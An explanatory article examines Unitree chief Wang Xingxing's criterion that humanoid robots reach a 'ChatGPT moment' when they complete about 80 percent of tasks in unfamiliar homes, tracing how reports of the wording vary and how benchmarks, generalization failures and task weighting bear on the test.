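# Wang Xingxing's 80 percent test for the "ChatGPT moment" of humanoid robots

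## What Wang said, and how the wording changed

Makers of humanoid robots hope to sell them as general workers for factories and homes. Current models can dance and do somersaults, but they do chores badly in unfamiliar places. On 20 August 2026 Wang Xingxing, founder and chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, gave a test for the "ChatGPT moment" of humanoid robots. He said it will come when someone can put a robot in an unfamiliar place, such as a home, and it completes about 80 percent of everyday tasks on spoken or written instruction.

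Wang spoke at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, which drew more than 300 exhibitors from 26 countries, Xinhua reported in *China Focus* (2026). The talk opened that day's main forum, one day after Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai. 杨 (2026) gives the talk's title as "From exhibits to products: the next decade of the humanoid robot industry" in *王兴兴：机器人的进化速度正在大幅提升，未来可能超出预估*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews.

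Wang founded Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016, and the company began with four-legged robots. Wang avoided humanoids for years because they looked too hard to build and to sell. The company changed course after customers placed orders and paid deposits in 2022 for a humanoid that did not yet exist, as Wang recalled in a 2025 speech published in English in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot's Embodied AI Remain Inadequate* (2025). Unitree is now the world's largest producer of robot dogs and the second-largest maker of humanoids by shipments, and most of its customers are universities and research institutes, according to a Reuters story carried by RTHK as *Unitree boss says 'ChatGPT moment' closer for industry* (2026).

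The Chinese public knows the company mainly for the robots that danced at the televised Spring Festival Gala in 2025. Wang has acknowledged that engineers collect the dance motions in advance, train the robot to reproduce them, and cannot adjust the sequence once it is running. A robot can perform such routines very well and still fail the 80 percent test, which puts it in a room it has not been prepared for.

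高 (2026) quoted the key sentence of the August speech in *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来*, written for China Science Daily. In rough translation, Wang said that if a robot is taken to any unfamiliar environment, such as a home, and can complete about 80 percent of daily tasks through voice or text instructions, the ChatGPT moment of embodied AI has arrived. Wang added that this would be the industry's real tipping point. The Reuters translation gives the place as "an unfamiliar household", omits the word "daily", and presents the whole sentence as something Wang hopes to see.

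OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and its success set off the present AI boom. According to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026), the phrase "ChatGPT moment" followed an older one, "iPhone moment", which Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang applied to ChatGPT in 2023. People now use "ChatGPT moment" for the point at which a technology moves from concept to widespread adoption.

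Wang's criterion is a little different, because it concerns what a robot can do, not how many people own one. A single laboratory could meet it with one machine and no customers. In a September 2026 speech, Wang predicted that companies and national resources from around the world would pour into the field once the criterion was met, according to 财联社's *王兴兴发声，事关机器人核心瓶颈* (2026). A robot could meet the criterion even if that prediction proved wrong. In a 2025 interview with People's Daily, which Geopolitechs also translated, Wang said that ethical and safety concerns would delay the robots' entry into homes.

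### Terms

Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a robot's body. Its training usually starts with pretraining, in which a model learns from a large, mixed collection of data. Engineers then often adapt the model to one job using recordings of that job, called task-specific data. Wang told the August conference that Unitree still had to retrain its robots for each new task and wanted them to generalize better before any large rollout.

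Wang's criterion is meant to test generalization, the ability to perform well in settings, with objects or on tasks that were not in the training data. A setting is the place where a robot works, including its layout, furniture, objects and lighting. It is unfamiliar if the robot's model has had no training data from it. Wang said that after enough data collection in one fixed setting, models can succeed there almost 100 percent of the time, but that the rate falls steeply when someone swaps the object or slightly changes the surroundings.

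A result is zero-shot if the robot achieved it without further training for the case under test. A case can be new in some respects but not others. For example, a robot that folds a towel in a stranger's kitchen is in a new home, but its training data may have included thousands of towels. Wang Xingxing does not use the word in the published versions of the criterion. *2026世界机器人大会 专题* (吴, 路 and colleagues, 2026), a page of conference coverage in China Electronics News, reports that Wang He, founder of the Chinese robot company Galbot, uses it in a similar definition.

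Wang He also described to the conference the two kinds of model that companies hope will help them reach the "ChatGPT moment". A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It can learn from large amounts of robot data, but only if each recording is labeled with the action. A world model predicts how a scene will change, often as video, and a robot can use the prediction to choose its actions. World models can learn from the vast stock of ordinary video, but that video does not show how many degrees a robot should turn each joint. Galbot is trying to combine the two.

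Wang Xingxing leans towards world models. In the 2025 speech he called VLA models simplistic and described an experiment in which Unitree trained a model to generate a video of a robot doing a task, then used that model to control a real robot. By August 2026 Unitree was putting more money and staff into world models than into anything else, according to the Reuters story. A robot with either kind of model could meet the 80 percent criterion, which concerns only what the robot gets done.

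### From a bottle of water to 80 percent

At the previous World Robot Conference, in August 2025, Wang's criterion did not include a percentage. According to the Geopolitechs translation, he said the moment would come when a robot could enter an unfamiliar room and, after a simple command, take a bottle of water to someone or tidy up. Liu and Qiao reported a stricter version in *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (2025), which Wang gave reporters in an interview during the same conference. In that version, the robot had to follow its owner's instructions in an unfamiliar place and smoothly hand the bottle to one person sitting among a large group.

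The crowd makes this harder than it sounds. The robot must work out which person the owner means, reach that person without knocking into anyone else, and let go of the bottle at the right moment. Any onlooker could tell whether the robot had passed, but the test covers only one errand. A company could spend a year collecting data on bottles and crowds and end up with a machine that did little else. Wang said in the 2025 speech that Unitree did not want an AI for a single function, such as folding clothes or cooking, so a one-errand test never fit the company's own goal well.

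Wang introduced the percentage three months later, at the Hongqiao International Economic Forum in Shanghai. China's industry and commerce ministries hosted a session there on humanoid robots on 5 November 2025, according to the forum's bulletin, *“人形机器人创新发展合作”分论坛活动简报* (2025). City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* reports Wang as saying that the moment would come when a humanoid could carry out about 80 percent of the tasks people gave it, in speech or writing, in an unfamiliar real-world setting. This first version of the test had a single 80 percent threshold.

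English-language reports disagree about what Wang said at Hongqiao. According to The Next Web's *Unitree's founder says robots are nearing a 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), published nine months after the speech, Wang set a double target of completing 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar scenes, with no training for the particular scene. Jungco's *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near 'ChatGPT Moment'* (2026) repeats the double target as Wang's earlier goal and credits The Next Web.

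A Chinese report from the day of the speech supports City News Service's account. 陈, 张 and colleagues (2025), in *【“近”观进博】王兴兴:我们一直在推进让机器人“真的干活”*, quoted Wang at length for the Global Times and its website, and the quotation has one figure for tasks and none for settings. Wang may have said more than they printed, but more likely The Next Web attributed a later wording to the earlier speech. The part about no prior training, however, does match what Wang said that afternoon.

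Wang said more in the long quotation than appears in most later versions. He introduced the criterion as a simple idea that might not be accurate. After giving the 80 percent figure, he described someone taking a humanoid to a place it has never seen and asking it to fetch a glass of water or take something to one of the journalists. The robot does this by itself, without having been pretrained on the place or having seen the object before. Wang said a success rate of about 80 percent in that situation would already be a breakthrough and would more or less amount to the ChatGPT moment.

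Within a few sentences, Wang used 80 percent to mean both a share of tasks and a success rate, and he has not said since which he means. Suppose the list has ten chores. One robot does eight of them every time and the other two never. Another attempts all ten and succeeds at each on four tries out of five. Both score 80 percent, but an owner could depend on the first for its eight chores, while the second might fail at any of the ten.

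The Hongqiao version was also the strictest about novelty, because it required the object as well as the place to be new. The condition about unseen objects is missing from every later report of the criterion. Without it, a robot could reach 80 percent by handling cups and bottles it had already practised with, so long as the home was new.

By March 2026 Wang had added a second threshold. Under this "double 80 percent" test, robots would have to complete 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar settings, as Ning reported in *China's Robotics Firms Race Toward Industry 'ChatGPT Moment'* (2026). The earlier versions didn't specify how many settings a robot must cope with. Now it had to succeed in most of them but could do badly in a few, so a trial in one home could no longer show whether a robot passes.

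### One speech, two wordings

In his August 2026 speech, Wang used both the single and the double wording, but most reporters quoted only one. *宇树上市后，王兴兴首场公开演讲谈了具身智能ChatGPT时刻* (胡, 2026), a brief filed for the business outlet Yicai at 10:04 that morning, gives only the double wording. China Science Daily and Reuters quoted the single wording.

Reports of the single wording also differ, even where reporters put the sentence in quotation marks. Two further accounts show how far the wording can drift. 王's *宇树科技王兴兴：快则两到三年、慢则五年到十年，机器人产业将迎临界爆发点* (2026), written for a research unit of the news site Phoenix, gives a direct quotation, while 鞭牛士's *王兴兴预判具身智能拐点* (2026), from a technology news outlet, gives a paraphrase.

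| Reported by | Form | Setting | Tasks | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 高, China Science Daily | quotation | any unfamiliar environment, for example a home | about 80% of daily tasks | voice or text |
| 吴 and colleagues, China Electronics News | quotation | any unfamiliar environment or home | about 80% of daily tasks, autonomously | voice |
| 王, Phoenix | quotation | any bedroom | about 80% of the home's tasks | none mentioned |
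| RTHK, from Reuters | quotation in English | an unfamiliar household | about 80% of tasks | voice or text |
| 鞭牛士 | paraphrase | unfamiliar homes of all kinds, with no advance customisation | about 80% of daily household tasks, independently | voice or text only |
| 杨, DoNews | paraphrase | any unfamiliar environment | about 80% of daily tasks | language or text only |
| 胡, Yicai | paraphrase | 80% of unfamiliar settings | about 80% of tasks | voice or text |

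Chinese reporters often tidy a speaker's sentences, even inside quotation marks, so it would be a mistake to rest an argument on a single word such as "autonomously" or "bedroom". But some differences in wording do change the test.

In the 2025 versions, Wang spoke of a room, an environment or an everyday setting, but in August 2026 he named the home. China Science Daily quotes him giving the home as an example, so an unfamiliar office or hotel would also count. In the Reuters quotation, which most English-language coverage has followed, the test covers only households. A robot that managed 80 percent of tasks in unfamiliar offices would therefore meet the criterion as China Science Daily quoted it, but not as Reuters did. Homes are probably among the harder settings, since no two families arrange their things the same way.

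The Chinese word for "any", *renyi*, can mean "every one without exception", but it can also mean "arbitrary" or "whichever you like". On the first reading, Wang contradicted himself within one speech, because the robot would have to succeed in every unfamiliar environment, while the double wording allows it to fail in a fifth of them. On the second, he meant only that someone other than the maker picks the place, and the two wordings are compatible. The second reading seems much more natural, and it fits the Hongqiao scene, in which someone takes a robot to a place it has never seen.

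The wording about instructions also changed. In 2025 Wang spoke of a simple command or an owner's instructions, and from Hongqiao onwards of voice or text. By August 2026 several reporters understood him to mean only voice or text. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote of voice commands or text "alone" in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*, a report for Fortune. This would rule out showing the robot what to do or steering it by remote control. The restriction appears in the paraphrases and not in the direct quotations, so it may be the reporters' inference. The inference is sensible, because a robot that needs a hidden operator has not completed the task on instruction.

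Since then, Wang has mostly used the wording with two percentages. On 9 September 2026, at a conference on private business, he spoke of about 80 percent of tasks in about 80 percent of unfamiliar settings, with voice instructions only, as 赵 reported in *宇树科技王兴兴：要完善人形机器人的“自我进化”能力* (2026) for China Youth Daily. He also repeated the tidying example from the 2025 speech, in which a person brings home a robot that has never been there before and casually tells it to tidy a messy room, which it does without any prior training. On 24 September, at a trade fair in Hangzhou, he gave the same two percentages and again mentioned only voice, according to 财联社. China Daily's account in October mentioned voice or text. No one has remarked on this variation, and it probably matters little, since software can turn speech into text before the robot's model receives it.

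Headlines about Wang's August speech also differed on how close the ChatGPT moment was. RTHK's headline called it "closer", The Next Web's described robots as "nearing" it and Jungco's as "near" it, while Fortune's said they were "still years" away. The speech gave some support to each. Wang told the audience "We are marching towards a 'ChatGPT moment' in embodied intelligence", but also said it could take two to three years at best and five to ten at worst. He conceded that Unitree's robots were less efficient than human workers. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant interviewed by Reuters, found Wang "notably sober" compared with the mood of the conference and the stock market debut. Fortune's headline is the better guide to the substance of the speech, because "marching towards" doesn't indicate how far away the moment is.

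### What Wang has left open

No version of the test includes a list of tasks. Wang has given a few examples since August 2025: carrying water to someone, taking an object to a particular person, and tidying a room. He has described the rest no more specifically than as "daily tasks". Without a list, no one can yet check whether a robot has reached 80 percent, and a maker free to choose the tasks could choose easy ones.

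Wang has not set a time limit either, and this already matters. In the August speech, as 杨 reported, he described robots that Unitree was testing on tidying a cluttered meeting room, with several things to do at once. They could finish, but slowly. Without a time limit, people could disagree about whether a robot that takes an afternoon to clear a table has completed the task.

It is just as unclear what help the robot may receive. The paraphrase in 鞭牛士 and the example of tidying without prior training suggest that customisation in advance is not allowed. The rules for help during the attempt are less clear, because Wang allows spoken instructions but has never said how many. An owner could give one instruction, "tidy the room", and leave, or could stand beside the robot and say "a little to the left, now close your hand". Both owners use only their voices, but the second works out much of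 the task for the robot.

The test also has no designated judge. At Hongqiao, Wang hoped that his own company, or a laboratory anywhere in the world, would reach the target in 2026 or 2027, and did not mention an outside examiner. Unitree is building a system in which AI writes control code for a robot and tests it in simulation and then on a real machine, and AI models and people grade the results together. 王 reported that Wang insists on keeping the human graders because a person can easily see whether a result is good or bad. But these graders work on Unitree's own development, and if a company announced that it had passed the 80 percent test based only on their grades, the public would have to take its word.

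## What makes a setting unfamiliar, and why robots fail there

Wang's test requires an unfamiliar setting, and a setting can be unfamiliar to a robot in several ways. Suppose a robot walks into a stranger's bedroom to make the bed. The home, the bedding, the wording of the instruction or the chore itself may be new to it. Even the robot's body may be new to the model controlling it, if engineers trained that model on a different machine.

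Each of these can change on its own. Engineers could bring the duvet and pillows from the training room to a new flat and give the usual instruction, so that only the home is new. They could stay in the training room and swap the duvet for a thicker one. They could change only the instruction, from "make the bed" to "get this ready for guests". They could ask a robot that has only folded towels in that room to make the bed. Or they could load the same model into a robot with shorter arms, which would have to walk round the bed to reach a corner the old robot could reach from where it stood.

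Wang has always required a new place, and at the Hongqiao forum in 2025 he also required new objects. He has never said that the chore must be new, which leaves room for tests like the one described in 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. In September 2026 the American robot maker Figure sent humanoids running its Helix 2.5 model into 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots had never entered the bedrooms or seen the beds or bedding. But Figure had trained the model on recordings of bed-making from other places, so its "zero-shot" result applied to the homes and objects but not to the task.

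### Sorting the kinds of novelty

Some researchers change several of these things at once and try to make sure that each is new. In *RDT2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a VLA under the "4U" protocol: unseen embodiment (the robot's body), scene, object and instruction. The training data included more than 10,000 hours of recordings of people doing chores with a handheld gripper that had a camera attached, made in over 100 homes and a dedicated facility. None of the movements in the data came from a robot. The researchers then ran the model on robot arms, without further training, 256 times for each of five simple tasks: picking up an object, placing an object, wiping, shaking a bottle and pressing a keyboard key.

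| What was new | How the researchers secured it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | two commercial arms that were absent from the training data | same models of camera and gripper as in training, and a starting pose that gave a similar view |
| Scene | three scenes that never appeared in training | all in a laboratory with constant lighting |
| Objects | a newly bought batch of more than 100 | everyday things such as towels and bottles |
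| Instruction | removal of test instructions that also occurred in training | training data already contained many AI-written paraphrases |

None of the protocol's four U's covers the task. Wiping, shaking and picking things up were all jobs that people had recorded at home. The meaning of "unseen" also shifts within the paper. In a separate test, in which the robot sets a table, an unseen scene is one with a different table background and different lighting, so the same kitchen could count as unseen after a change of tablecloth and light bulb.

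*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts novelty more finely, into 22 types. It starts from a task the robot already does, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and changes one thing. The change is visual if it alters the robot's camera image, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioral if an expert would have to move differently to succeed. A change can be more than one of these. A duvet of another color is only a visual change, since the same movements will still make the bed. A higher mattress is both a visual and a behavioral change. A duvet that looks identical but weighs twice as much is a purely behavioral change, which the robot can't detect until it lifts the duvet.

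In a new home, the surfaces, clutter, lighting and furniture height usually all change at once, so researchers can't tell from a failure there which change caused it. To find out, they have to vary one thing at a time. *Physical Words* (2026) does this with a robot that picks up a sheet of A4 paper. One test adds distracting items to the background, another moves the sheet, and a third replaces it with napkins, notebooks or tennis balls.

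Gao and colleagues ran 885 trials with three VLAs on a real robot arm. The models generally performed better under purely visual changes than under changes that required different movements, although moving the camera, a visual change, also caused them a lot of trouble. So a robot could do well in a flat with strange wallpaper and badly in one where the worktop is ten centimetres higher.

### Proving that something is new

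The home is the easiest thing to keep out of the training data, because it has one address and a company knows where it has sent its robots and data collectors. The company can also agree not to visit or map the home beforehand, and it won't be able to do either if someone else picks the address at the last minute.

It is harder to confirm that an object is unfamiliar, because factories make thousands of identical towels. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by buying objects for their tests. Figure used an AI model and human reviewers to confirm that the toys, towels and bedding in its test did not appear in the task-specific data. As 腾讯科技 describes it, that check did not cover the far larger pretraining data.

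Figure's pretraining collection, Index, shows how hard a full check would be. Members of the public supply the videos by filming themselves doing chores and other work. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, people in 108 countries have downloaded the app, and 30 minutes of video arrive every second, which is about 1,000 hours of raw video every 33 minutes. Each 1,000 hours contains 116 different environments and 1,146 different objects. Nobody can look through it all for a particular towel. Software can search for similar images, as Figure already does to discard near-duplicates, but someone would have to decide how similar a towel must be to count as seen, and a search that found nothing would not prove that the towel was absent.

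Figure instead gives the weaker assurance that no single test task makes up more than 1.90 percent of the pretraining data, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). This shows that Figure did not build the collection around its test, but 1.90 percent can still be a lot of practice. The same share of one day's raw uploads would be about 820 hours.

Instructions and tasks raise the same problem. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a model from the American company Physical Intelligence. They say their training data are too broad for them to tell, in general, how new a test instruction is. They got round this partly by making some instructions deliberately odd, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". They also asked the robot to do the opposite of what it had learned, by putting the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. Reversing a task is a useful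 check because a robot that only copies its training data will visibly get it wrong.

With a person coaching it step by step, the same model could load a sweet potato into an air fryer, although the company had no robot recordings of that task. Similar appliances did appear in other contexts in videos of people and in outside datasets. Computer-generated training data make it even harder to tell whether a task is unfamiliar. NVIDIA says its robot model GR00T N1.5 performed new kinds of actions "zero-shot" only in the sense that nobody had recorded a person steering a robot through them. The model had trained on generated examples of those same actions.

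How much it matters whether the robot has seen the objects before depends on the purpose of the test. A buyer has no reason to mind if the robot has seen the same towel before, as long as it folds the one in the bathroom. It matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned to handle towels or has memorized a few. For Wang's criterion, the home is the most important thing to check, since the robot would have to deal with whatever the family owns.

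### Wang's explanation

In August, Wang described a sharp fall in performance when a model that almost never fails in a fixed setting is given a new object or put in new surroundings. At a business summit in Shenzhen on 17 November 2026, he still called weak generalization the industry's main problem and said that robots often need retraining when the setting changes, as 钛媒体 reported in *宇树科技王兴兴：机器人行业首要痛点是模型泛化能力不足* (2026).

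In the August speech he blamed the fall on poor "alignment" between the model's inputs and outputs and the real world, according to 中华网's *王兴兴谈通用机器人发展* (2026). A language model's inputs and outputs are both numbers that stand for text, so almost nothing is lost at either end. A robot, however, loses some information or accuracy every time it senses or moves. Its camera may give the wrong distance to a pillow, for example, and its arm may stop slightly short of the model's target. Wang said the general direction of a movement is usually fine, but small errors in the last centimetres or millimetres are enough to make the task fail.

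A robot making a bed might reach for the correct corner of the duvet but close its fingers just short of the edge. Errors like this add up over a long chore. If the chore takes ten grasps and each succeeds 95 percent of the time, all ten will succeed only about 60 percent of the time.

Figure reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that touch sensors and palm cameras let its robot pick out single pills and push exact doses from a syringe, which it couldn't do before. This gives Wang some support, since he would expect better inputs to improve the last part of a movement. But the robot also had a new model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the sensors alone.

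The imperfect camera and motors Wang cites can't by themselves explain the drop in success, because they are just as imperfect in the fixed setting, where he says success approaches 100 percent. Training most likely made up for their errors in the old setting and stopped doing so in the new one. A model trained on enough recordings of one table and one cup can learn to correct for the errors of that particular camera and arm when it reaches, but the same correction may be wrong in another kitchen.

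### The rival explanation: narrow training data

Many robotics researchers would say robots fail in new places because their training covered too few places. Figure put this view in a heading, "Generalization is a Data Problem", when it announced Index.

If physical losses are the main cause of failure, models should cope well with changes in a simulator, where no gripper slips and no joint is worn. Most failures should be near misses, and better sensors and hands should help more than recordings from more homes. If narrow data are the main cause, models should fail in simulators too, often badly, by going for the wrong object or place. More varied data should then help even with the same hardware.

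Results from simulators mostly count against Wang. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, with test scenes almost identical to the training scenes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, changed the scenes for three VLAs of a kind that scores above 90 percent on LIBERO. When they moved the objects in one group of tasks, two of the models scored zero and the third, π0.5, scored 38 percent.

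The models' failures are more informative than their scores. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup but still told the robot to fetch the dressing, it picked up the soup. When they took the bottle away, the gripper closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they typed nonsense in place of the instruction, the robot made almost the same movement as before. The models had memorized movements and layouts and repeated them whatever was in front of the camera, so these were not small errors of precision. A simulated camera still flattens a scene into pixels, so a simulator does not remove every loss that Wang has in mind, but it is hard to see how that would explain why the robot moved almost the same way when the instruction was nonsense.

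Newer models do much better, but even in simulation they often fail when the objects are rearranged or the camera is moved. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes seven things separately: the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of the objects. OpenVLA, one of the two models that had fallen to zero, averaged 15.6 percent on it. In October 2026 *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8 percent for a new model, which scored 94.1 percent with new backgrounds but only 58.4 percent with new layouts and 60.9 percent with a moved camera. Success also falls as the changes get larger. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports a success rate of 90.5 percent at the mildest of five levels of difficulty and 56.3 percent at the hardest.

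The trouble with moved cameras suggests that a narrower version of Wang's idea may be right. A moved camera's picture may contain as much information as before, but a given spot in the picture now corresponds to a different spot in the room. A model that has learned to link the two for one camera position will send the arm to the wrong place. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that one model's success rate fell by 78.8 percentage points, to 9.8 percent, when only the camera moved. The paper attributes this drop to the way the model ties movements to a flat grid of image patches. It also argues that models differ in robustness partly because of their design, especially how information passes from the part that interprets images and language to the part that controls the arm.

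*SimpleMemVLA* also has some evidence for Wang's point about inputs. Its model did worst on a few image distortions, including a blur that shifts the apparent positions of objects. A robot with wrong information about where objects are will miss them, however broad its training. At their most severe, these distortions cut success to between 39 and 47 percent.

Evidence from real robots favors the data explanation more clearly. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports that success in unfamiliar homes rose steadily with the number of training environments. With about 100 environments, the model did nearly as well as one trained in the test home itself. In another comparison, the robot had to put specified objects into a drawer, and its training data included no objects of those kinds. The full model succeeded 94 percent of the time. A version trained without pictures and text from the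 web succeeded 74 percent of the time, and one trained without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes succeeded 31 percent of the time. The robot's cameras and arms were the same each time, so physical losses can't explain the difference. But removing a dataset reduces the amount of data as well as its variety, so some of the drop may have come from the smaller amount.

Figure ran a similar comparison with Helix 2.5. Pretraining was the only difference between two models, and it raised success in the 30 homes from 9 to 56 percent. Data can also improve precision, which Wang finds lacking. Dishwasher racks allow only about a centimetre of error, and Figure says in *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* that a model that had folded towels and sorted packages learned to load a dishwasher with "just new data". That was a new task, but it was not a test in unfamiliar kitchens.

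More training data has helped with some kinds of change but not others. Gao and colleagues compared two versions of OpenVLA, one trained on a much larger and more varied collection from many kinds of robot. The larger collection raised average success from 22 to 48 percent on changes that were both visual and behavioral, but made no significant difference when the camera had moved or an object had a new size or shape. The collection may have contained too little variety of those kinds. Or models may need a better way to work out positions and shapes from pictures, which would relate the problem to Wang's point about inputs and outputs.

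The RDT2 experiment partly tests both ideas. Liu and colleagues put the same type of camera and gripper on the robot arms as on the handheld device, which removed much of the mismatch between what the model had learned and what the robot saw and did. They also collected an unusually large and varied set of recordings, 10,000 hours in total. Despite both measures, they say the success rate on new robots, scenes, objects and instructions "is not high".

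The two explanations can both be true. Physical imprecision makes manipulation hard everywhere, and it is a real difference between robots and language models. But narrow training data better explain the sharp fall that Wang describes, because they account for why a model that copes with imprecision in one room fails in the next. Unitree seems to be acting on this explanation by spending heavily on world models, which can learn from ordinary video. That should broaden the data its robots learn from, but it won't make their hands more precise.

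Larger training sets will probably make better hands and sensors matter more, because once a model reliably goes to the right object in any room, most of the remaining failures will be near misses. Companies that test robots in unfamiliar homes could track this shift by recording how each attempt fails. A hand that closes a centimetre short of the pillow is evidence for Wang's explanation, but a robot that reaches for a pillow that isn't there has a problem with its training.

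## Which tasks make up the 80 percent

Wang's test has no list of tasks and no rule for how much each task counts. The same robot can pass or fail badly depending on which tasks someone chooses and how they weight them.

Suppose a home has 20 kinds of task. The robot succeeds 95 percent of the time on 8 of them, such as fetching drinks and picking up toys, and only 10 percent of the time on the other 12, such as cooking and ironing. If every kind counts equally, the robot scores 44 percent. But a family might want drinks several times a day and ironing once every two weeks. If the 8 easy kinds make up 83 percent of what the family asks for, the robot scores about 81 percent.

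In both cases, if the easy kinds of task carry a share s of the total weight, the score is 0.95s + 0.10(1 − s), which reaches 80 percent when s is a little over 82 percent. The table applies this formula to four ways of weighting the tasks. The shares for frequency and time are made up, on the assumption that the jobs this robot does well are short and common.

| How the tasks count | Share of the weight on the 8 easy kinds | Score |
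|---|---|---|
| every kind equally | 40% | 44% |
| by how often they occur | 60% | 61% |
| by the time they take people | 25% | 31% |
| by what the residents ask for, once they know the robot | 83% | 81% |

A company that tests only a few chores gives every other task zero weight. Figure, for instance, tested three chores in its 30 homes.

### Where one task ends and the next begins

Even if every kind of task gets equal weight, the result depends on what counts as one kind. American government coders use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* (2025) to classify how people spend their days. Its single category for interior cleaning includes making the bed, mopping the floor, cleaning the toilet and taking out the trash. Someone designing a test could count these as one kind of task or four.

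The choice affects the score. Suppose the 20-task list had five kinds of task in place of "picking up toys", one each for toys, clothes, books, shoes and cushions, and the robot was equally good at all five. The list would then have 12 easy kinds and 12 hard ones, and the robot's score would rise from 44 to 52.5 percent.

Weighting by frequency has the same weakness. *A Quantitative Analysis of Activities of Daily Living* (Petrich, Jin and colleagues, 2021) reports how often people do everyday tasks, to help designers of robot arms for disabled people decide what to work on. The most frequent task was opening and closing doors, including cabinet doors and drawers, at 94 times a day. In a home with 94 door movements and 20 other chores a day, a robot that could only open and close doors would score 82 percent.

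Most owners would ask a robot to open a cupboard only as part of another task, such as fetching a cup. But someone in a wheelchair who can't reach the handle may well ask it just to open the door.

Counting is also difficult. The figure of 94 came from sensors built into the home. Wearable cameras, which took two pictures a minute, missed many quick openings. For eating and drinking, the cameras recorded 8.8 instances a day and the sensors 4.4.

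### How often, and for how long

Official time-use surveys cover far more people. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people in 2025 and asked each to describe one day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The figures below come from the bureau's *Time spent in detailed primary activities* and are averages for everyone aged 15 and over, including people who did not do the activity that day.

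| Activity | People who do it on an average day | Average time per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing food and drink | 61.8% | 34 minutes |
| Cleaning up the kitchen and food | 25.0% | 9 minutes |
| Cleaning the rest of the interior | 23.4% | 20 minutes |
| Looking after pets and other animals | 19.5% | 8 minutes |
| Caring for children in the household | 17.3% | 22 minutes |
| Laundry | 16.3% | 10 minutes |
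| Lawn and garden | 10.0% | 11 minutes |

The percentages only roughly measure frequency because a person who washes up three times in a day counts once. A test based on them would still differ from one based on time. On an average day, about twice as many people look after animals as work in the garden, but gardening takes more time overall. Kitchen cleanup is slightly more common than other cleaning but takes less than half as much time.

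Cooking matters most under either weighting. People spend about two hours a day on household activities, as the survey defines them, and 28 percent of that time goes to preparing food and drink. A robot that did everything else perfectly but could not prepare food would score 72 percent by time, or 95 percent if food preparation were one of 20 equally weighted kinds of activity.

The household total excludes caring for people, which is a separate category in the survey. Americans spend an average of 1.99 hours a day on household activities and 0.49 hours caring for and helping members of their own household. If both belong on the list, a robot that did all the household activities and no caring would score just over 80 percent by time, so it could pass without being able to feed a baby or help anyone out of bed.

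The same robot would fail in China. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on China's Third National Time Use Survey (No. 2)* (2024) puts housework at 77 minutes a day and accompanying and caring for family members at 30 minutes. A robot that did all of the housework and none of the care would cover 72 percent of that time. The comparison is rough, because the American category includes gardening and repairs, while the Chinese figure for care includes tutoring children and talking with relatives. Still, the result can clearly depend on whether care counts.

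Weighting tasks by time also undervalues the errands Wang likes to use as examples. The Chinese survey leaves out any activity shorter than seven minutes, so fetching someone a glass of water would have no weight. A diary that records only one main activity at a time also misses most of the work of watching children. American adults who live with a child under 13 spend 5.1 hours a day with a child in their care while mainly doing something else, such as cooking or watching television.

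### Letting the residents choose

At Hongqiao, Wang described the 80 percent as a share of the tasks people give the robot, so the residents' own requests may be closest to what he had in mind. Those requests would probably not match the time-use figures. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,461 Americans to rate activities from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted a robot to do them. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and recreation such as playing games scored lowest.

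*Why Automate This?* (Ray, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from this survey with the American time-use data and found no correlation between how long an activity takes and how much people want it automated. The coefficient was 0.03, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly. People were keener to automate activities that made them less happy or caused them pain. Preparing food takes more time than any other household activity, yet it ranked last among them for automation, while kitchen cleanup ranked high. A robot that can wash up but not cook would therefore score much higher if tasks were weighted by how much people want them automated than if they were weighted by time.

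People also want robots to do different tasks. Men ranked laundry much higher than women did, and women ranked repairs and garden care higher. Ray and colleagues found that men tended to want robots for activities they spent less time on than women did. The same robot could therefore score differently in two homes just because different people were giving it instructions. Under the double 80 percent test, a home whose residents only ask for drinks would count as much as one whose residents ask for dinner.

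A more serious problem with using requests is that people soon stop asking for what a robot cannot do. Say the family in the 20-task home starts with 100 requests a week, 60 for the easy kinds and 40 for the hard ones. The robot completes 57 of the easy requests and 4 of the hard ones, for a score of 61 percent. After repeated failures, the family makes only 12 hard requests a week and does the rest of that work itself. The robot now completes about 58 of 72 requests, or 81 percent, so it passes the test even though it does slightly less work than before.

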